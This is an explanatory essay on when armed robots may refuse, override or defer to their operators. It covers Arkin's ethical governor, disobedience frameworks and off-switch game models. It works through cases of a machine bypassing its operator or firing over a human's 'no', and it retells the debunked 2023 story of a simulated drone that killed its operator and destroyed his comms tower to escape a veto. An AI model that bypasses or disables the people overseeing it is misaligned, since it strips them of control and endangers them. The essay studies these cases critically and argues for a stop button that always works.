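In this section, a weapon "refuses" to fire when its software withholds a shot that an authorised person has ordered. Automatic recovery on a fighter jet overrides the pilot to save the pilot, but a weapon that refuses to fire usually protects someone else, who has no say in the dispute.

A designer can give an armed robot three separate powers: to withhold a shot its operator has ordered, to fire after the operator has said no, and to pause and ask the operator to confirm. The table shows how much the first two differ under the error rates and harms assumed earlier for the checkpoint and for incoming missiles. Results are per 1,000 vehicles or radar tracks, and the units of harm are comparable only within a column.

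| What the robot may do | Civilian vehicles fired on | Attackers missed | Total harm, checkpoint | Total harm, missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only obey | 120 | 40 | 1,280 | 1,260 |
| Withhold a shot the soldier orders | 12 | 56 | 232 | 1,686 |
| Fire when the soldier says no | 188 | 4 | 1,888 | 214 |
| Both | 80 | 20 | 840 | 640 |

At the checkpoint, letting the machine refuse to fire spares 108 civilian vehicles but lets 16 more attackers through. Letting it fire over the soldier's objection gives worse results than having it simply obey, and also leaves the soldier unable to call off an unlawful attack. Against missiles the ranking reverses, but only under the earlier assumptions.

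How safe it is for the robot to ask for confirmation depends on how well the soldier corrects mistaken orders on a second look. In this example the robot would query 124 of the soldier's orders, 108 of them against civilian vehicles. If the soldier corrected half of those mistakes and reversed none of the correct orders, the robot would still fire on 66 civilian vehicles, for a total harm of 740. To match the result of a flat refusal, the soldier would have to catch about 97% of the mistaken orders. Confirmation also takes time, and if the soldier never answers and the robot holds fire, the effect is the same as a refusal.

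### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, produced the best-known design for a weapon that can refuse orders. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) ask whether a lethal robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order, and answer with "an unequivocal yes".

Arkin's "ethical governor", named after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits, sits between the software that proposes a shot and the hardware that fires it. It checks each shot against prohibitions, which come mainly from the law of war and stay the same across missions, and obligations, which come from each mission's rules of engagement. Each constraint has a logical form that the software can evaluate, such as "target identified and close to a cultural landmark", and a plain-language explanation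 for people.

| Step | Test | If the shot fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has somebody authorised lethal force for this mission and accepted responsibility? | No shot |
| 2 | Is the robot certain enough of what the target is? | No shot; the robot may move to get a better view |
| 3 | Is the shot free of every prohibition? | No shot; the robot reports which constraint applied and replans |
| 4 | Does at least one rule of engagement require the shot? | No shot; the mission continues |
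| 5 | Is there a weapon and an aim point that keep harm to civilians within the limit? | No shot |

The governor permits a shot only if it passes all five tests. The fourth test makes the governor stricter than the law, because the robot may not take even a lawful shot unless someone has told it to.

One simulated test recreated a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral. A drone identified the fighters inside a zone where it was allowed to attack, and its control software proposed a strike. The governor blocked the strike at the third step because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another test, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected every release point that would have damaged either building and chose one that might still kill the people in the taxi. The designers made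 up the weapon data and the limits on civilian harm, so the tests show that the logic runs but do not establish whether the limits are right.

In the checkpoint case, the governor's main weakness is its second step, which takes the target's class and the certainty of that class as inputs. Arkin assumed that sensors would one day supply both accurately. If the robot classifies a family car as a car bomb with high confidence, every later test starts from that mistake. The governor can stop a shot that breaks the rules given the robot's information, but it has no independent way to find out that the information is wrong.

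### Overriding the refusal

Arkin and colleagues make it much easier to stop the gun than to release it. One person can instantly cancel the robot's permission to fire, without reading anything first. If the governor has locked the gun, two people, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior, must each send a coded authorisation to release it. Neither message may originate on the robot.

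Before the gun unlocks, the screen lists every constraint that the shot would violate, with an explanation and any expert opinion on similar cases. The operator has to acknowledge each violation. The software then notifies higher authorities, and a record goes to military lawyers and international authorities. From that point, Arkin and colleagues class the machine as an extension of the soldier rather than an autonomous robot, and the people who overrode it accept all responsibility for what it does. If the robot still detects a violation when the operator is about to shoot, it uses the third power, a pause for confirmation, and shows one more warning before it lets the operator fire.

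They advise against using it and suggest that "it may be wise to omit it entirely". Without it, the system can only err by not firing.

Their description is logically flawed because it treats both kinds of override as one switch that reverses whatever the governor has decided. Suppose the soldier presses the switch to stop a permitted shot, and a second later the governor detects a prohibition and withdraws permission itself. The switch now reverses the refusal, and the gun can fire unless the software also requires the second person. Separate controls remove the problem, and Arkin described the controls as separate to Communications of the ACM, comparing the stop to a big red button marked "don't shoot".

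The release procedure is too slow for the checkpoint. The platoon commander has only seven seconds to answer, and the soldier would also have to read and tick off the violations. In practice, the robot's refusal would be final, although the soldiers would still have their rifles and the barrier.

The procedure also fits the wrong kind of dispute. Arkin and colleagues follow the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who allows leaders to override the laws of war only when they face an "imminent catastrophe", so their override is for people who know they are breaking the rules and think they must. A soldier at the checkpoint is more likely to believe that the robot has misread the car. The form would make that soldier accept responsibility for a violation that the soldier believes is not happening.

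### Unlawful orders and lawful mercy

The case for letting a robot refuse orders is based on the law on soldiers. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a war crime on orders escapes punishment only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey, the soldier did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to shoot a prisoner is manifestly unlawful, so the soldier has to refuse it.

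A robot cannot owe a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders, meaning orders that an ordinary person would find obviously unlawful. Designers can only build something with a similar effect, and it would block different orders from those a person would refuse. Arkin and colleagues mention video from an Apache helicopter whose pilot, having wounded a man, was told to kill him. Most people would see what is wrong with that order, but a sensor may not be able to tell a wounded man from one taking cover. On the other hand, a robot with a map of protected sites can block a strike on a hospital that a tired officer has forgotten about.

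In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) discuss a different kind of refusal, one that mostly concerns lawful orders. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but never obliges them to. George Orwell wrote of seeing an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War run along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't. Shany and Shereshevsky think this freedom to hold back is part of human dignity, both for the person who aims and for the person who can still hope to be spared. An autonomous weapon removes that freedom even if it follows every rule better than a human would. They conclude that a person should be able to intervene during the engagement.

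Arkin's governor illustrates what worries them. Arkin writes in his table that the system "is obligated to fire" once a shot passes every test. If the rules of engagement cover enemy soldiers in that trench, the man with the trousers dies unless somebody presses the stop button in time.

Their argument applies very differently to the three powers. A robot that only withholds shots preserves Orwell's freedom not to shoot, because the soldier can still decline to give the order, but a robot that fires after the soldier has said no takes that freedom away.

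Shany and Shereshevsky concede that the benefit of weapons that greatly reduced suffering might outweigh the loss of choice. They also accept that their argument would weaken if machines could imitate human restraint, though they see few signs that states plan to build such machines, and that soldiers' emotions include anger and cruelty as well as pity. Another difficulty is that, for software that only recommends targets, they count a formal ability to say no as enough, even under heavy pressure. By that standard, a soldier with three seconds to object to a shot that takes five seconds to assess would still have a choice.

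### Which refusals should the soldier be able to reverse?

Computer scientists call useful refusals "intelligent disobedience", a term from guide-dog training. A guide dog told to cross a road stays put if a car is coming. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, sets out five steps by which a machine could do the same. The machine keeps a standing goal, interprets the immediate instruction, infers the plan behind it, checks whether that plan conflicts with the standing goal or the immediate one, and responds to any conflict by asking, suggesting an alternative or, if necessary, overriding the instruction.

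At the checkpoint, the standing goal might be to spare civilians and the instruction to fire on a van. The robot infers that the soldier wants to stop the van before it reaches the barrier, detects a bus behind it, and offers to lower the barrier instead. A refusal hinders the soldier much less if it comes with another way to reach the same end. Mayol-Cuevas (2022), in *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research*, describes a small working example in which a handheld robot was helping a person lay coloured tiles. When the person reached for a black tile that the pattern didn't need, the robot declined to pick it up and pointed at the red stack.

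The guide dog is a weaker precedent than it looks, because a dog that refuses to cross leaves its owner safe on the pavement, while a gun that refuses to fire may let a car bomb keep coming. Mirsky's scale also goes well beyond refusal. At a higher level of autonomy, disobedience means breaking the limits people have set, as when a warehouse robot drives through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. For an armed robot, the equivalent would be firing outside its orders.

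Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, ask when the human's decision should be final. They want every refusal to come with reasons, and sort those reasons by whether the user may reverse the refusal. Their examples are household robots and taxis, so the right-hand column below is adapted for combat.

| Reason for refusing | May the user reverse it? | Example with an armed robot |
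|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No | The gun has jammed |
| Danger to the user | Yes | The soldier is too close to the target |
| Danger to others | No | A school bus is behind the target |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency | The barrel is overheating |
| Illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes, by accepting liability | The orders forbid firing in this street |
| Another task matters more | In an emergency | The robot is tracking a drone |

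Slavkovik and colleagues would let users accept a risk to themselves but not impose one on bystanders, who cannot consent to it. They would also let users make a machine break the law, because they regard machines as tools that carry out a person's will. In one of their examples, a passenger makes a robot taxi do an illegal U-turn on the way to hospital.

These two rules conflict when applied to a weapon. An order to fire on a civilian is both illegal and dangerous to others, so the rule about illegal orders makes the refusal reversible while the rule about danger makes it irreversible. Taken literally, the rule about danger would also block every lawful shot, since the target is a person too. It has to mean danger to people who are not lawful targets, but the disagreement between the soldier and the robot is often about whether the people in the car are lawful targets.

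A better rule for a weapon is to let soldiers challenge a refusal only when they dispute the facts behind it. If the robot withholds a shot because it has classified the car as a taxi, and the soldier has seen a rifle at the rear window, the soldier should be able to enter that fact and have the robot run its checks again. If the order is to fire on a marked hospital and the soldier does not dispute that it is a hospital, nobody at the checkpoint should be able to unlock the gun. Soldiers could lie, but the log would record the specific false statement with a name and time. The bigger problem is that soldiers are often wrong about the facts. If they reversed every refusal, the total harm in the first table would rise from 232 back to 1,280.

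### Objections to a gun that can say no

The most direct objection is that people die when the robot wrongly refuses to fire. In the example, wrong refusals let 16 attackers per 1,000 vehicles through, and the soldiers at the barrier bear the risk. Because they have the barrier and their rifles, that risk is easier to accept than at a post that relies on the robot to shoot down drones. At such a post, the robot, like the soldier, should block a shot only for a specific reason.

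An enemy who learns the constraints can also trigger them deliberately, by parking beside a cemetery or painting a red cross on a van. Human gunners face the same tricks, and the law protects real hospitals whoever is aiming. But a trick that works on one robot works on every robot with the same software, and an enemy can use it widely before an army can update that software. An enemy could also attack the override, by forging an authorisation to unlock the gun. Arkin's two independent messages from outside the robot make forgery harder but add delay.

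Commanders may object that they cannot plan around a weapon that might not fire. How serious this problem is depends on how the robot decides when to refuse. Slavkovik and colleagues describe three methods: a fixed list of orders to reject, a series of checks triggered when a threshold is crossed, and patterns learned from experience. A commander can read the list and the thresholds in advance, but not the learned patterns. Arkin's design prohibits changes to the constraints during a mission and requires the operator to read and accept every obligation before it starts. A system like this that refuses an order is following an earlier human order instead of a later one. The lieutenant at the barrier is therefore in dispute with whoever wrote the rules of engagement, usually someone of higher rank.

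Responsibility is the hardest of these problems. A soldier who knows that the robot's software blocks bad shots may order a doubtful one and rely on the software to catch it. If it doesn't, the soldier can say that the software allowed the shot. Arkin and colleagues try to prevent this by making operators type their names to accept responsibility before each mission. They tested whether the software displayed the right obligations to an experimenter posing as a new user, but they left for later work the question of whether this changes what people do. A typed name records who made the decision but doesn't show that the person understood it. It also cannot relieve a programmer who wrote a bad constraint, or a commander who chose the wrong road, of responsibility.

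### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of when a robot should let its human operator stop it. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure whether a proposed action is good, which the human knows. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, which is worth zero, or tell the human what it intends and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off.

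Suppose acting is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting alone is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2,

so a robot without a human to ask should switch itself off. A perfect human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which makes waiting worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

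People make mistakes, and Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend the model to a human who chooses wrongly with a set probability. (Their main theorem has a misprint in the formula for waiting; the version in the proof is correct.) If the human errs at a rate *e* whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth

6 × (1 − *e*) − 8 × *e* = 6 − 14*e*.

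If the human errs 20% of the time, the value of waiting is 3.2, still well above zero. It falls to zero when the human's error rate, *e*, reaches 6/14, or about 43%. Beyond that point the robot should switch itself off. Waiting becomes worse than acting alone only when *e* passes 57%, so firing unasked is not the best choice for this robot at any error rate.

That result supports the operator's authority only if the robot is sufficiently unsure that the action is good. Suppose the robot estimates the chance that it is good at 0.9. Acting alone is then worth 7, and waiting is worth 9 − 11*e*, which is more than 7 only if the human errs less than about 18% of the time. The robot would therefore stop deferring to a soldier who errs 20% of the time, even though the soldier is as reliable as before. If the true chance is 0.6, the robot will bypass the soldier and take an action worth −2 on average.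 A rule that assigns authority based on the robot's confidence fails when the robot is confident and mistaken, which is when the operator's authority matters most.

A single error rate can also mislead. An operator who approves everything is wrong only when the action is bad, which is 40% of the time. That error rate is below the 43% limit, but waiting for this operator is worth −2, the same as not asking. Wängberg and colleagues avoid this problem by using separate error rates for good and bad actions, and an army would need to measure both.

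Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not have an off switch. Their example is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where a big red off button would be irresponsible. Their model can distinguish a trained soldier from a toddler only by their error rates. It leaves out the soldier's legal duty to stop an unlawful attack, and that the soldier may have to answer for failing to. It also assumes that the human and the robot agree on what +10 and −20 stand for, and that the robot loses nothing by asking, which is never true when a car is 20 seconds away.

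### When each side knows something different

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption. They prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make all the decisions without any loss. When each side has information the other lacks, a machine that shares the human's goals may sometimes do best by bypassing even a perfectly rational human.

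In their example, a person wants to delete files and knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, while the machine can detect whether its code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while new code is worth −5 and +5. If the machine always asks permission, the person's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on 1.0, for an average of 1. If the machine runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because old code can do little damage and the person, who can't see the code, would otherwise block it on version 1.0, where it works.

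Garber and colleagues show that telling the human more can, counterintuitively, make the machine defer less. A limited channel for messages between the two can have the same effect. But if either side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision.

For the checkpoint, this supports sending the soldier the robot's picture, or the robot the soldier's reason, before turning to any formula for who prevails. It does not justify a robot that bypasses the soldier. The worst mistake in the file example loses 5 points and crashes a computer, and an army may reasonably give up some average performance for a rule that soldiers can remember and that always lets them stop the gun. Such a rule also doesn't depend on the right incentives, because a stop button that cuts power to the firing circuit works whatever the software calculates.

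### The drone that did not attack its operator

People often cite a story from 2023 as proof that military AI has already turned on its operators. According to PolitiFact, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference, held in London on 23 and 24 May that year, about a simulated test. In his account, a drone was assigned to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, with a human giving the final order. Its training had rewarded it for destroying the sites, so when the operator said no, it killed the operator. After further training taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to reach it.

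No such test took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes a notice that the society added to its website on 2 June. In it, Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke", called the story a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military, and said, "We've never run that experiment." An Air Force spokeswoman, Ann Stefanek, told reporters that the service "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations", TheBlaze reported. Uncorrected versions of the story remain online. One by Asia Times opens with "a startling simulation" and mentions only further down that Hamilton had stressed that it was hypothetical.

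Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, and the off-switch game shows why someone might think so. A machine that is certain of its objective, and is not rewarded for obeying, gains by disabling its off switch whenever it expects the human to stop an action it scores as good. That is a reason to test for such behaviour, but Hamilton's story is not evidence that any weapon has behaved this way.

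The story also leaves out a detail that matters for design, which is whether the drone could fire without a human's final order. If it needed that order, killing the operator or cutting the link would not have helped, because the order could no longer arrive. The attack makes sense only if the drone was allowed to fire when it received no reply, or if its software could release the weapon without the required order.
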